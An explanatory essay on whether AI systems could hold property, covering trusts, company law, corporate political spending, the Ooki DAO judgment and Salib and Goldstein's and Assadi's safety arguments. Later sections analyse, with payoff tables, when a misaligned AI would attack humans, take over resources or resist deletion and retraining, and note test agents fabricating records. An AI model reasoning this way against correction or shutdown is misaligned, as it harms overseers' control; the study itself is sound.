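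Of the available options, present law comes closest to allowing a purpose trust. Crawford thinks the law "most likely" permits a trust to maintain an AI companion forever. Suppose a widower leaves $300,000 to keep his companion chatbot running. A human trustee pays the server bills, and an enforcer can sue if she doesn't. The chatbot has no title to the money and no control over it, and in Minnesota the trust would be unenforceable after 21 years. Crawford argues, however, that purpose trusts give trustees too much discretion and raise questions of fairness about who gets the wealth, and she would cap their duration and size.

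The trustee of a trust set up to maintain an AI system has a duty to keep the system running. If it began to behave dangerously and she switched it off, the enforcer could take her to court. She would probably win, because a trust's purpose must be lawful and consistent with public policy, but she might wait a few weeks for legal advice before acting. A well-drafted trust would expressly allow her to turn the system off.

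A trust to carry out whatever lawful choices an AI agent makes is more doubtful. The Code lets a trustee select the purpose but has no provision for letting software do it. The comments also treat frivolous or capricious purposes as invalid. Scottish courts can strike down purposes that are unintelligible, impracticable or unreasonable, and in 1907 they refused to let a banker's estate pay for statues of himself and his family on a tower in Oban. A court might also refuse to let a trust pay for printing one poem a million times because an agent chose it.

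### Which controls would still work?

The controls that carry over best act on the property. A time limit ends a trust whether the trustee is a bank or a program, provided the law also specifies who gets the remaining money, as Illinois law does. A court can redirect a fund or release the excess without the manager's agreement. These controls depend on someone within the court's reach holding the assets, which would not be the case for cryptocurrency if only the program had the key.

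Outside enforcers could also oversee an AI trustee, and their work might be easier than with a human one. Brown expects AI systems to be good at keeping detailed records, and an enforcer could read every message and payment instead of relying on a trustee's annual summary. The enforcer would have to get the records from the bank or the server, though. Agents in the vending tests sometimes made things up, so an AI trustee's own accounts would be poor evidence against it.

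Personal liability is the control that fails most clearly when the trustee is an AI system. A human trustee who loses 50,000 dollars held for a nephew may have to sell her car to repay it. An AI trustee without assets could not repay the loss, and giving it assets to pay damages would create what critics fear, an AI system that owns property. Courts can already require a trustee to post a bond, which is an insurer's promise to cover losses. A bond would protect the nephew, but it would do little to restrain the AI system unless the insurer insisted on monitoring it.

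The duty of loyalty would also bind the wrong party if the trustee were an AI. The trustee in *Keech* took the lease because he wanted the profits for himself, so taking them away removed the temptation. An AI trustee has no personal finances. Its conflicts of interest would more likely come from its developer, for example if it kept buying computing services from the company that built it. To be useful, the duty would have to apply to that company.

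Trust law also relies on conscience and reputation. A family solicitor who cheats a client may never work again, and most would be ashamed to do it. Objective standards can partly replace these restraints. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks reports a proposal by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin to treat AI systems as "risky agents without intentions" and judge them by such standards rather than by their intent. Much of trust law already works this way, since a court can ask whether a sale got the best price without knowing what the seller was thinking. But if the sale did not get the best price, somebody still has to pay for the loss.

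Removal is the hardest safeguard to assess. Courts regularly replace bad trustees, and the old trustee usually cooperates because a judge can jail one who refuses. With an AI trustee, the order would have to go to whoever runs the server or holds the account. A court asked to approve an AI trustee could and should require from the start that a bank hold the assets and follow the court's instructions in any dispute.

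## What do corporations show about property held by an artificial person?

Companies own much of the world's wealth. Supporters of AI ownership point out that society already lives with very rich non-human owners. Critics answer that companies gained political power along with their wealth, and that they still need people in order to act.

### How a company keeps its assets separate

Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, argue that a firm needs managers who can commit it to contracts and a pool of assets that creditors can seize if the firm breaks those contracts. A human trader already meets both needs, because her contracts bind her and her creditors can seize most of what she owns. A company also meets both, but its assets are separate from its owners' belongings.

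The separation protects both the owners and the company. If the two sisters' bookshop fails, limited liability stops the shop's creditors from taking their houses. If one sister runs up 200,000 dollars of personal debt, her creditors can claim her share of whatever the LLC pays its members, but they cannot take the shop's stock. The bookshop's assets go first to its own landlord and suppliers.

Hansmann and Kraakman think shielding the bookshop from the sisters' creditors matters more than limited liability, because the sisters could not achieve it through contracts alone. They would need the agreement of everyone who might ever lend either of them money. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017) describes this theory as dominant among scholars of business law.

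The shield between a company's assets and its owner's creditors would be valuable to an AI system that managed the company. If a program controls money in its founder's own bank account, the founder's creditors can take the money when he goes bankrupt. If a company owns the money, they can usually take over only his stake in the company. A memberless LLC, if courts accept one, would have no owner whose creditors could take over a stake in it.

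### A bootmaker and his company

The leading case on separate ownership is the House of Lords' *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd*, decided in 1896 and reported in 1897. Aron Salomon sold his boot-making business to a new company in 1892. The Companies Act 1862 required seven shareholders, so he, his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each. The price was over £39,000, which one of the judges called extravagant. Salomon ended up with about £1,000 in cash, £10,000 in debentures (loans that a company secures on its assets and must repay before its ordinary debts) and another 20,000 shares, which gave him 20,001 of the 20,007.

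Strikes and a slump in the boot trade soon ruined the company. Salomon had borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip against his debentures and lent the money to the company. The company's assets were enough to repay Broderip, with about £1,055 left over. Salomon claimed the remainder as owner of the debentures, which left nothing for the ordinary creditors, whom the company owed £7,733.

The company's liquidator demanded the £7,733 from Salomon personally. The trial judge agreed, reasoning that the company was only Salomon's agent. The Court of Appeal also ruled against Salomon, and one of its judges thought that Parliament had wanted seven members with "a mind and a will of their own". The House of Lords reversed the decision because the Act required seven shareholders but did not require them to be independent or to have a substantial stake. Lord Macnaghten held that a company is "a different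 person altogether" from its members, so the company owed the debts.

The judgment is relevant to whether courts would let a program run a company whose members do nothing. Scherer doubted that judges would read a business statute literally enough to allow this, but the Lords read the statute before them very literally. Lord Herschell accepted that Parliament might not have foreseen a company like the one in the case, but thought that judges had "to interpret the law, not to make it". However, Lord Halsbury began from the fact that "seven actual living persons" held shares, so the case would help a founder who recruited a thousand passive members much more than one who left the company with no members.

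### The controls on companies

Modern company law gives other people several ways to restrain a company and those who run it. An AI manager would weaken some of these restraints more than others.

| Control | How it works | If an AI system runs the company |
|---|---|---|
| Directors' duties | The company can sue a careless or disloyal director, and a court can ban him from the job | A ban might work, but the system has no money of its own to pay damages |
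| Owners' votes | Shareholders can replace the board | Works if humans have the votes and can cut off the system's access to the accounts |
| Audit | An outside accountant checks the books, mainly in larger companies | Works if the auditor gets records from the bank as well as from the system |
| Disregarding the entity | After serious abuse, a court makes the owners pay the company's debts | Works only if there is an owner with money |
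| Dissolution | The company closes, and its assets go to creditors and then to owners | Ends the company, but the program could start again with another one |

Courts rarely disregard a company's separate legal identity. Scherer (2016), in *Digital Analogues (Intro)*, gives two typical grounds for doing so: shareholders knowingly put in too little money to cover the company's debts, or they used its money as their own. Both grounds assume that the company has shareholders. If a court disregarded the separate identity of an LLC with no members, there would be nobody behind it to hold liable.

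Hansmann and Kraakman write that criminal penalties and damage to a person's reputation can also make a firm keep its promises, but are poor substitutes for assets that creditors can seize. An AI system cannot go to prison, and it may be able to escape a bad reputation by changing the company's name, so people who deal with an AI-run company depend even more on the company's assets.

### Losses that fall on strangers

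The Lords had little sympathy for Salomon's unpaid suppliers. Herschell remarked that nobody has to trust a limited company, and Macnaghten thought the creditors had "only themselves to blame". The creditors knew they were dealing with a company and could have looked up who owned it. This reasoning is fair to a leather merchant who sells on credit, but not to a pedestrian run over by a delivery robot. Hansmann and Kraakman's theory does not cover the pedestrian either, because they use "creditors" to mean people to whom a firm owes something under a contract.

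Business owners have long split their property among companies to limit their liability. In 1966, New York's highest court decided *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a case brought by a man whom a taxi had badly injured. The taxi's owner had ten companies, each with little besides two cabs and the legal minimum of 10,000 dollars in insurance. The court held that this was not enough to make the owner pay personally, and that the legislature could raise the minimum if it was too low.

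AI systems would make this kind of splitting cheaper. Suppose a firm has 200 delivery robots and 2 million dollars. If it keeps them in one company and a robot causes 500,000 dollars in injuries, the victim can collect the whole amount. If each robot has its own company with 10,000 dollars, the victim can collect at most 10,000 dollars and the robot, and the other 199 companies keep 1.99 million dollars. Managing 200 sets of accounts, contracts and tax returns would be tedious for a human firm, but an AI agent could do it at little cost. Registering the companies would cost 10,000 dollars at the 50-dollar filing fee that LoPucki found in Arizona.

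Splitting a firm in this way doesn't require AI personhood, and a ban on personhood could leave victims worse off. *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood* (Ehrett, 2026) describes an Ohio bill that would deny AI systems any legal personhood and make their owners, users or makers responsible for the harm the systems do. But the bill would also protect the parent company of a firm that uses AI unless there was evidence of intentional wrongdoing. The parent of the 200 robot companies might therefore owe the pedestrian nothing, even though it had chosen to give each company so little money. Delaware's draft bill is better on this point, because an AIC's member could lose limited liability if the company had too little capital.

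### From property to political spending

Ehrett writes that when the United States was founded, a business corporation had only the powers in its charter. The Supreme Court protected companies' contracts and property first. In 1819 it held that New Hampshire could not rewrite the charter of Dartmouth College, because the charter was a contract. In the 1880s it began to treat railway companies as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment, which protects property and equal treatment.

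States could still keep companies out of politics. *Montana Passes Trio of Ballot Issues* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that Montana banned corporate election spending in 1912, after mining magnates known as the Copper Kings had long dominated the state. But in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that states could not stop companies from spending on ballot questions. In *Citizens United* (2010), it extended this protection to spending for or against candidates, as long as the company does not coordinate with a campaign. The Court struck down Montana's ban in 2012.

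According to the law professor Constance Van Kley in MTPR's *'Montana Plan' ballot initiative aims to end dark money spending in Montana* (2026), earlier rulings had let governments limit corporate political spending so that individual donors kept some influence. In 2010, *Citizens United* held that equalising influence was not a good enough reason for such limits.

Spending by outside groups on federal elections then rose to more than $4 billion in 2024. Hawaiʻi Public Radio's *Gov. Green signs law that targets corporate influence in politics* (2026) puts this at almost 12 times the 2008 total, while the figures in KTVU's *New Hawaiian law limits corporate spending on politics* (2026) imply about 29 times. Both cite the watchdog OpenSecrets, so the multiples probably differ because they cover different kinds of spending. Neither figure measures what companies spent, because outside groups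 also spend money from rich individuals.

Companies went from property rights to political ones, though it took about 160 years to get from Dartmouth College to *Bellotti*. The judges in *Bellotti* reasoned that political speech is valuable to the people who hear it, whoever pays for it, and not that owning property gives a right to campaign. Ehrett quotes a similar argument from Character.AI's lawyers, that the First Amendment "protects speech, not just human speakers". If courts accepted that argument, an AI system's political messages might be protected even if the system owned nothing, though its property would determine how much advertising it could buy.

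### Can a legislature grant property without politics?

A supporter of AI ownership can reply that a legislature would grant AI systems property rights without political rights. Scherer describes a limited form of personhood in which AI systems could own property, sue and be sued, though he asks whether free speech rights would follow. Canada and France have made this separation for companies without much trouble, letting them own property but not donate to candidates for national office. Even in the United States, a foreign citizen living abroad can own land and shares but cannot pay for advertisements that support a candidate. The Supreme Court let that ban stand in 2012.

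Two American states are now testing whether they can deny companies the power to spend money on politics. In November 2026, about 65% of Montana's voters approved Initiative 194, which supporters call the Montana Plan. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, devised the legal theory behind it. Under this theory, states create companies and decide what powers they have, so a state can decline to grant the power to spend on elections, and a company without that power can't use a right to spend. In *Montana's plan to curb election spending* (Tester, 2026), written before the vote, former senator Jon Tester defends the plan and argues that *Citizens United* concerned companies that already had this power and never held that a state must grant it. Hawaii passed a similar law in May.

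The law firm Holtzman Vogel says in *Montana Adopts Ballot Initiative to Ban Corporate Election Spending* that the Montana measure clearly conflicts with *Citizens United*, which ruled out restrictions based on a speaker's corporate identity. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce makes much the same argument in *U.S. Chamber Challenges Hawaii Law Restricting First Amendment Rights* (2026), which announces its suit against Hawaii. Opponents of Montana's law went to federal court within 48 hours of the vote, according to Between The Lines' *Montana Voters Back Bold New Challenge to Supreme Court's 'Citizens United'* (2026).

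The critics of the two laws probably have the better reading of the precedents. If a state could avoid the First Amendment by calling a restriction a limit on corporate powers, *Citizens United* would protect very little, and the present Supreme Court seems unlikely to accept that. But an AI-run company with no human members would have a weaker claim to political rights than the Chamber's members, because the majority in *Citizens United* relied partly on the idea that companies are associations of citizens. The reasoning in *Bellotti* about the value of speech to listeners would still support the company's claim.

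The history of American corporations gives critics of AI ownership a good argument about political spending but a poor one about other rights. Montana banned corporate political spending in 1912, and judges struck down the ban a century later, so a statute alone is not a permanent limit. But companies have never gained the vote, and since 1906 the Supreme Court has denied them the privilege against self-incrimination. A legislature that wanted to let AI systems own property but keep them out of politics would have a good chance of succeeding in Canada or France. In the United States, it should wait to see what happens to the laws in Montana and Hawaii.

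The Montana law's penalty would also work badly against an AI-run company. A company that breaks the law loses privileges such as limited liability and perpetual existence, but losing limited liability would not deter a company that has no shareholders. The law exempts individuals. UA.News' *Montana approves limits on corporate election spending* gives the example of Elon Musk, who could still spend his own money there although Tesla could not. An AI system might therefore get round the law through a human nominee.

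### Are companies a good comparison?

Companies have a mixed record, even with humans in charge. The English East India Company had human directors and shareholders, and it ruled much of India with its own army. Its directors did not prevent the harm it did there, but Parliament was able to pass a law in 1858 that transferred its rule to the British government, because the people who worked for the company mostly complied. The government later dissolved the company.

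Baeyaert (2025) argues in *Beyond Personhood* that AI systems differ from companies because a company operates through shareholders, directors and officers whom the law can hold to account, while an AI system may produce results that even its developers did not foresee.

A company needs people to carry out its plans, and any of them might restrain it by refusing an order or telling a journalist. Suppose a company wants to dump toxic waste and ten employees have to know about it. If each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting the plan, and they decide independently, the plan goes ahead about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If ten copies of one AI model did the same jobs and all decided alike, with the same 10% chance, the plan would go ahead 90% of the time. Claudius and Seymour Cash, which ran on the same model, had a similar weakness.

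Copies of one model can also make a company safer. If the model refuses to dump waste 99% of the time, the plan goes ahead in only 1% of cases, far less often than with the ten employees. Human staff also give in to pressure from a boss or to fear for their jobs. Whether copies are safer than human staff therefore depends on how reliably the model refuses harmful orders, and the vending tests suggest that this varies a lot between models.

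Companies can already exist forever and replace employees who die, so an AI's permanence is less of a difference than it seems. But an AI manager can itself stay forever, while a ruthless chief executive eventually retires and a successor may change course. An AI manager also works too fast for ordinary supervision. If it makes 40 decisions a day, a board that meets every three months has about 3,600 to review at each meeting.

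An AI system is also harder to punish than a company. A company is a single entity with a registered name, and a court can fine or close it. Ehrett asks whether responsibility for a harmful conversation would fall on the chatbot or on the underlying model, which runs across many data centres.

Companies are therefore a fairly good comparison for an AI-run business that humans own and staff, such as the gift shop in San Francisco. Its owners can dismiss Luna, and its two employees can refuse to do something illegal. Companies are a poor comparison for a business with no humans in it, because there has been almost no experience with such businesses.

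### The Ooki DAO judgment

One American court has dealt with an organisation that ran largely on software. From 2019 a company called bZeroX operated a program that let anyone bet borrowed money on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 the company handed control of the program to a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), later called Ooki DAO, whose members voted using digital tokens. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates this kind of trading in the United States, alleged that the founders had transferred control to escape the law. In 2022 it sued the DAO itself.

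Ooki DAO had no office where the CFTC could deliver the lawsuit. According to Bits of Blocks, the court let the CFTC deliver it through the chat box on the DAO's website and post it on the DAO's online forum. Nobody came to defend the DAO. Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case* suggests that members stayed away because anyone who appeared might have become personally liable.

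In June 2023, Judge William Orrick held that the DAO was an unincorporated association and therefore a "person" that could break the Commodity Exchange Act (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment*, 2023). He imposed a penalty of $643,542, or $214,514 for each of three violations, and banned the DAO from continuing the illegal trading. He also ordered the removal of its website, and the CFTC (2023) said this order covered the firms that hosted the site or registered its address.

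This is only modest evidence that courts can control such organisations. Because the DAO did not respond, the judge assumed the CFTC's factual claims were true, and Blockworks notes that default judgments have limited force as precedent. DL News reported that the judgment held no individual members liable and that it was unclear how the CFTC would collect the money. Kramer Levin's *Ooki DAO Default Judgment* called collection the real test of whether some DAOs are "enforcement proof". The CFTC had more success with the founders, whom it had found liable in a separate order.

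The CFTC could also sue Ooki DAO because it had people in it. Under California law, an unincorporated association is a group of persons with a common purpose. Orrick found that the token holders controlled keys that could be used to change the program's code, stop trading or move funds. If AI systems had held all the tokens, there would have been no persons to form an association, and the CFTC would have needed another defendant. An LLC with no members might be easier to sue, since it is on a public register and normally has an agent to accept legal papers.

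The order about the website did not depend on finding any members, and Orrick thought it might be the only way to make the trading ban effective. Web hosts are ordinary companies with staff and addresses, so a court can give them orders even when it cannot tell who, or what, is in charge of a site. But a program on a blockchain can keep running after its website disappears, and people who know how to reach it directly can still use it.

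## Would property rights for AI systems make people safer?

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, think that denying property to AI systems adds to the danger. In their 2026 Virginia Law Review article, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that a capable misaligned system is most dangerous when it has nothing to lose, and that being able to own property and trade would give it a reason to leave people alone. Their argument does not depend on whether AI systems are conscious or deserve anything.

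The argument applies to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can predict what people will do and plan around it, and have what Salib and Goldstein call moderate power. A moderately powerful system is roughly as capable as a human, so it might escape human control but might also lose a fight. Rights can make a difference only for systems in this range, because people can switch off a much weaker system, and a much stronger one would win regardless of the law.

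### Why each side would strike first

Salib and Goldstein describe a game in which "humans" are one player and "AIs" are the other, much as theorists of war treat a whole country as one player. Each can attack the other or ignore it. Humans attack by deleting the AI, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by doing anything that permanently stops people from pursuing their goals. Neither side gains from a limited attack. For example, an AI that killed only the executive who planned to shut it down would then face everyone else.

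| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better either way, and humans face the same payoffs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

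Humans have a reason to attack AI systems because the companies that make them also own them. A company whose system shares 40% of its goals would rather run one that shares 80%, and the police and courts would help it make the change. The change benefits the company but exposes everyone to the risk that the AI retaliates. The AI can't pursue its own goals on the side because the company owns all its time and everything it earns. Threatening to punish the AI would achieve little because it already expects to be deleted.

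The payoffs are assumptions, and different ones could make the problem disappear. If a surprise attack on a peaceful opponent brought 2,500 instead of 5,000, each side would do best to ignore the other as long as it expected the same in return, and peace would be possible without any new rights. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games are possible, but they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

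### A promise not to switch the AI off

A government could try to reassure the AI by banning people from deleting it or changing its goals, but its owner could still make it work all day. In Salib and Goldstein's version of this arrangement, an AI that obeys gets 1,500 and the humans who use it get 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by fighting. This peace depends on people continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

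The arrangement also works only for some payoffs. The AI will fight unless it gets more than 1,000, and humans would rather leave it alone unless they get more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. In the original game, a one-sided attack leaves 5,000. If it left 3,999, the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy both.

Even with suitable numbers, the AI would have little reason to believe the promise. Keeping an unwanted system takes money and computing power, and the more generous the protection, the more people would save by withdrawing it. If the AI is becoming more powerful, people also have a reason to attack while they can still win. The Greek historian Thucydides blamed the Peloponnesian War on Sparta's similar fear of Athens's growing power. An AI that expected people to think this way would want to attack first.

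The two sides also could not rely on a contract not to fight. If one side broke it by destroying the other, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit, and there might be no court left either.

### How trade changes the game

Courts can enforce smaller bargains. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it liked. Without a contract, whoever performs second has a reason to cheat. In Salib and Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. If only one side cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the cheated side can sue, cheating brings only 2, so both sides do better by keeping the bargain.

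A successful attack yields 5,000 once, while each trade yields 3 to each side and can be repeated. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001. People can also expect to profit from honouring these contracts, so the AI has more reason to trust people to keep them than to keep a bare promise. A legislature could still confiscate all the AI's earnings, but people would then lose the gains from all later trades.

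Contracts are useless to an AI without property rights, because its owner could take each payment as it arrived. The AI also needs tort rights, which would let it sue people who damage it or its property. Without these, people could threaten to damage the AI unless it accepted their terms. Salib and Goldstein give the example of the Portuguese Inquisition, which took everything its victims owned and often picked rich merchants. Foreigners could not recover loans to imprisoned merchants, so they became reluctant to trade with any Portuguese merchant.

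Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their activities private, and they take no firm position on political rights.

Their calculation leaves out impatience. They say including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the AI is very patient. If each trade counts for 1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/0.01, or 300, far short of 5,000. The discount would have to be below 0.06% per trade. That allows a discount of about 20% a year if there is one trade a day, which is easy to meet, but it requires almost perfect patience if there is only one trade a year. So the result depends on how large and frequent the trades are compared with what an attack could win.

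Nobody can know which trade will be the last. If both sides knew, each would want to attack just before it. Each would expect this of the other and want to attack earlier still, and so on back to the first trade.

Even when trade is worth more than an attack, both sides must expect it to continue for peace to hold. An AI that is sure people will attack still does better by fighting. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks people are more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance that people will trade peacefully is enough. This is why Salib and Goldstein want rights to come early. By giving up profits they could take by force from a weak AI, people would show stronger ones that they meant to keep the peace.

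Some evidence suggests that trade makes people less violent. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on countries found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as studies finding the opposite. But the great powers of 1914 traded heavily with one another and still fought, in what some historians consider a preventive war. All of this evidence comes from humans, who cannot copy themselves and who need one another in ways that an AI may not.

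### Owners who fear the next seizure

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AI owners would protect human property even if they had no use for human work. He asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska, whose non-federal property is worth roughly a trillion dollars. They could amend the Constitution to make it legal, and they would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that owners elsewhere would fear being next, and people would stop working and investing.

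His historical example is Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took crops from peasants and banned private trade. The economy collapsed, and Lenin retreated from these policies within a few years. The civil war also contributed to the collapse, but few economists would deny that the seizures did great damage.

Assadi argues that if AI systems own property under the same law as people, each of them has a reason to defend that law. An AI that helped rob humans could be the next owner its partners rob. It need not like people or share their values to see this risk. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips, a standard example of a misaligned system, might get more of them by working, investing and buying them than by attempting a risky revolt.

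Assadi also thinks that denying rights to AI systems could unite them against humans. Enslaved people who revolted sometimes killed free people indiscriminately, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French there. An AI with its own property might instead side with the people it did business with.

The two arguments depend on different conditions. Salib and Goldstein's argument requires people to have something worth buying, but their model works even if all AI systems act as one. Assadi's argument doesn't depend on human labour, but it requires many AI owners who do not fully trust each other. If one AI were powerful enough to take everything alone, the other owners' fears would not matter to it.

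### When would an attack pay?

Property can make an AI both less willing and more able to attack, as a simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an AI gains 1 a year from trading with people and values each year's gain 5% less than the previous year's. Lasting peace is then worth 1/0.05, or 20. An attack would end the trade, and the AI would gain 30 if it succeeded and lose 10 if it failed. If the chance of success is p, the attack is worth 30p − 10(1 − p), which is more than the value of peace when p is above 75%.

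If an AI has no rights, and people let it run but it gains nothing from them, peace is worth 0 to it, and attacking is the better choice if its chance of success is above 25%. If it expects people to delete it, a loss of 10, the same as from a failed attack, then attacking is the better choice even with a tiny chance of success. Salib and Goldstein describe this danger.

Savings give an AI more to lose if an attack fails. An AI that has saved 10 and would forfeit the money after a failed attack gains on average from attacking only if its chance of success is above 80%. With savings of 60, the chance must be above 90%. But the AI could also use its savings to pay for servers, weapons and human helpers. The third column below is based on an assumption about how much these would help an attack succeed.

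| The AI's situation | An attack pays above | Its chance of success | Does an attack pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rights, expects deletion | 0% | 20% | Yes |
| No rights, expects to keep running | 25% | 20% | No |
| Rights but no savings | 75% | 20% | No |
| Rights and savings of 10 | 80% | 50% | No |
| Rights and savings of 60 | 90% | 95% | Yes |

Property rights make people safer in the first case, but in the last case they make more dangerous AI systems possible. In the second case, an AI that feels reasonably secure without owning anything has no reason to attack at these odds, but giving it property that later grew to 60 would make it dangerous.

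The effect on people's safety depends heavily on what the AI buys. Government bonds that a court could freeze would give it a lot to lose and help it little in a conflict with humans. A private server farm would help it a lot in a conflict and give it little to lose.

Assadi's argument depends on how much the AI would gain by winning. If a successful attack frightened other owners so much that the AI gained only 20, attacking would be no better for it than peace, even if it were certain to win. This is an advantage over Salib and Goldstein's argument, which weakens as the AI becomes more certain of winning.

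The calculation covers only open attacks. Trade could continue after a secret crime unless someone discovered it. A theft that brought in 2, with a 5% chance that people found out and stopped trading with the AI, would have an expected value of 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9. An AI with property could therefore still profit from crime, as human owners sometimes do, and people would still need police and fines.

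### Could AI systems end up owning nearly everything?

Trade might keep the peace while AI systems gradually acquired most of the world's wealth. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could backfire if a moderately powerful AI used its earnings to become so strong that it no longer feared people or gained from trading with them. To prevent this, they propose legal duties, including bans on buying weapons or political influence. They also argue that such an AI would have attacked anyway without rights, so at worst rights would delay the conflict, though people might then face a stronger enemy.

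This reply works only if conflict really was almost certain. Salib and Goldstein admit that property could increase the risk from an AI that needed only a little more money to become a threat. But they say such a system probably counts as moderately powerful, which in their model means it would attack without rights. Whether it would attack is an empirical question that a definition can't settle. The AI in the second row of the table might stay peaceful for years if nobody gave it money.

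Peace could also leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war between people and an AI that would destroy 20% of all resources and that either side was equally likely to win. Each side could expect 40% from fighting, so each should accept any deal that gave it more. If the AI's chance of winning rose to 95%, it could expect 76% from a war and people only 4%. A peaceful bargain might then leave people with barely more than 4% of all resources.

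Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, a companion to the safety article, suggests taxing large fortunes held by humans or AI systems and redistributing the money. It also argues that faster growth could make up for a smaller share. If AI systems consumed half of all resources, people would still be better off once the economy was more than twice as large as it would have been otherwise. This would take about 36 years if the economy grew by 5% a year instead of 3%. The benefit depends on the AI share staying at half, so people would need enough control of the legislature to tax AI-held wealth if it kept growing faster than their own.

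People's property might be safer from theft in one respect if they owned only a small share of the total. Suppose AI systems own 100 units of property and people own 10. If AI systems took the 10, they would gain on average only if their risk of losing everything in later seizures was below about 9%. If people owned 1 unit, the risk would have to be below about 1%. But seizing a very small share might frighten other owners much less.

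### What if people have nothing left to sell?

Salib and Goldstein agree that their plan fails if people have nothing that AI systems want. AI systems might buy land and raw materials for a while, but eventually people would have sold everything that AI systems could put to better use than they could. After that, the argument depends on AI systems still wanting human labour.

People may stay better than AI systems at some jobs, such as delicate manual work, for longer than many expect. Even if they do not, trade can continue because of comparative advantage, which depends on what each party gives up to do a job. Salib and Goldstein imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 of paid work. Betty would take an hour and charge $300, so Alice hires her despite being twice as fast.

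An AI might hire people for the same reason. Salib and Goldstein's example is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers and that is better than people at everything. If it is short of computer chips, it can't use the chips that control its maintenance robots to find primes. It may prefer to pay people to look after its servers, perhaps with a vaccine formula that it can produce easily. People don't need advanced chips to live, so hiring them leaves more chips for finding primes.

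If the AI is short of energy instead, this no longer works. People need energy to live, and the AI can do the same work with less. Salib and Goldstein write that it would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". They suggest that a powerful AI might solve the problem by inventing fusion reactors, but trade alone would not ensure that.

Comparative advantage also does not guarantee a wage high enough to live on. If a robot could do an hour of server maintenance with chips and electricity worth $2, the AI would not pay a person more than $2 for the same work. Wages would stay high only if chips stayed scarce and valuable, and an AI that wanted more chips would have good reason to build them.

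Salib and Goldstein answer that human work could grow as a share of the economy. In the twentieth century, farming and manufacturing became much more productive, their goods became cheaper, and their shares of the economy shrank relative to labour-intensive work, where productivity grew more slowly. Human work's share could grow in a similar way if AI systems made most goods very cheap, but only in work where people were still hard to replace.

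The safety that trade provides also depends on how long people will have something to sell. In the trade-or-attack example, if people had nothing to sell after ten years, peace would be worth about 8 instead of 20, and an attack would be worthwhile if its chance of success were above 45%. With only one year of trade left, that threshold would fall to 27.5%. An AI could therefore trade peacefully for years and become steadily more dangerous as human work lost its value. At that point, the case for people's safety would have to rest on Assadi's argument, which applies to those who live entirely off what they own.

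### Stronger groups have taken weaker groups' property

British settlers in Tasmania took nearly all the land in the early nineteenth century. Assadi considers this the most plausible case in which total expropriation benefited the people who carried it out. The Aboriginal Tasmanians had been cut off from mainland Australia for about 12,000 years, and he says they had no authorities the settlers could negotiate with. Settlers killed many of them in a short war, and the colony then removed most of the survivors.

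His account makes the case look more exceptional than it was. The colonial government did find people to negotiate with. Its agent, George Augustus Robinson, persuaded many of the survivors to move to Flinders Island, where most of them died. (The Aboriginal Tasmanians did not die out, and many people in Tasmania today descend from them.) The settlers could talk to the people whose land they wanted and took it anyway, which is evidence against the hope that communication will protect a weaker group.

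Assadi points out that conquerors often did not take everything. Some royal houses in India kept their lands under British rule until 1948, and the Mongols and the Spanish conquistadors also left some property with the peoples they conquered. He also argues that the United States harmed itself when Andrew Jackson's government took the Cherokee's land despite its treaties with them, because other tribes then had less reason to trust American offers, which made later wars worse.

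The seizure of Cherokee land is still a troubling precedent. The Cherokee had treaties, and many had taken up the settled farming that American governments encouraged, so they had done much of what Assadi hopes will protect people. Settlers' property remained secure after the seizure because settlers did not expect the government to treat them as it had treated the Cherokee. AI systems that own property might likewise conclude that the seizure of human property did not threaten their own.

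Assadi takes history to show that expropriation is most likely when two separate societies meet suddenly and one is far stronger. He expects AI systems to join the economy gradually, much as Amazon exists alongside a man selling ice cream on a beach. Amazon is vastly better organised but does not steal his stock. (It also answers to the same police and courts, which is probably a large part of the reason.)

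A sudden jump in AI ability could prevent that gradual mixing. If each doubling of total research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software, AI systems doing the research could improve faster and faster. Assadi thinks there may be a 50% chance that recent progress has met this condition. But he puts the chance of runaway improvement at only 5 to 10%, because the supply of chips would be fixed while it happened and AI systems would have to produce their own data. This estimate is a personal guess, and if it is too low, his case for property rights is much weaker.

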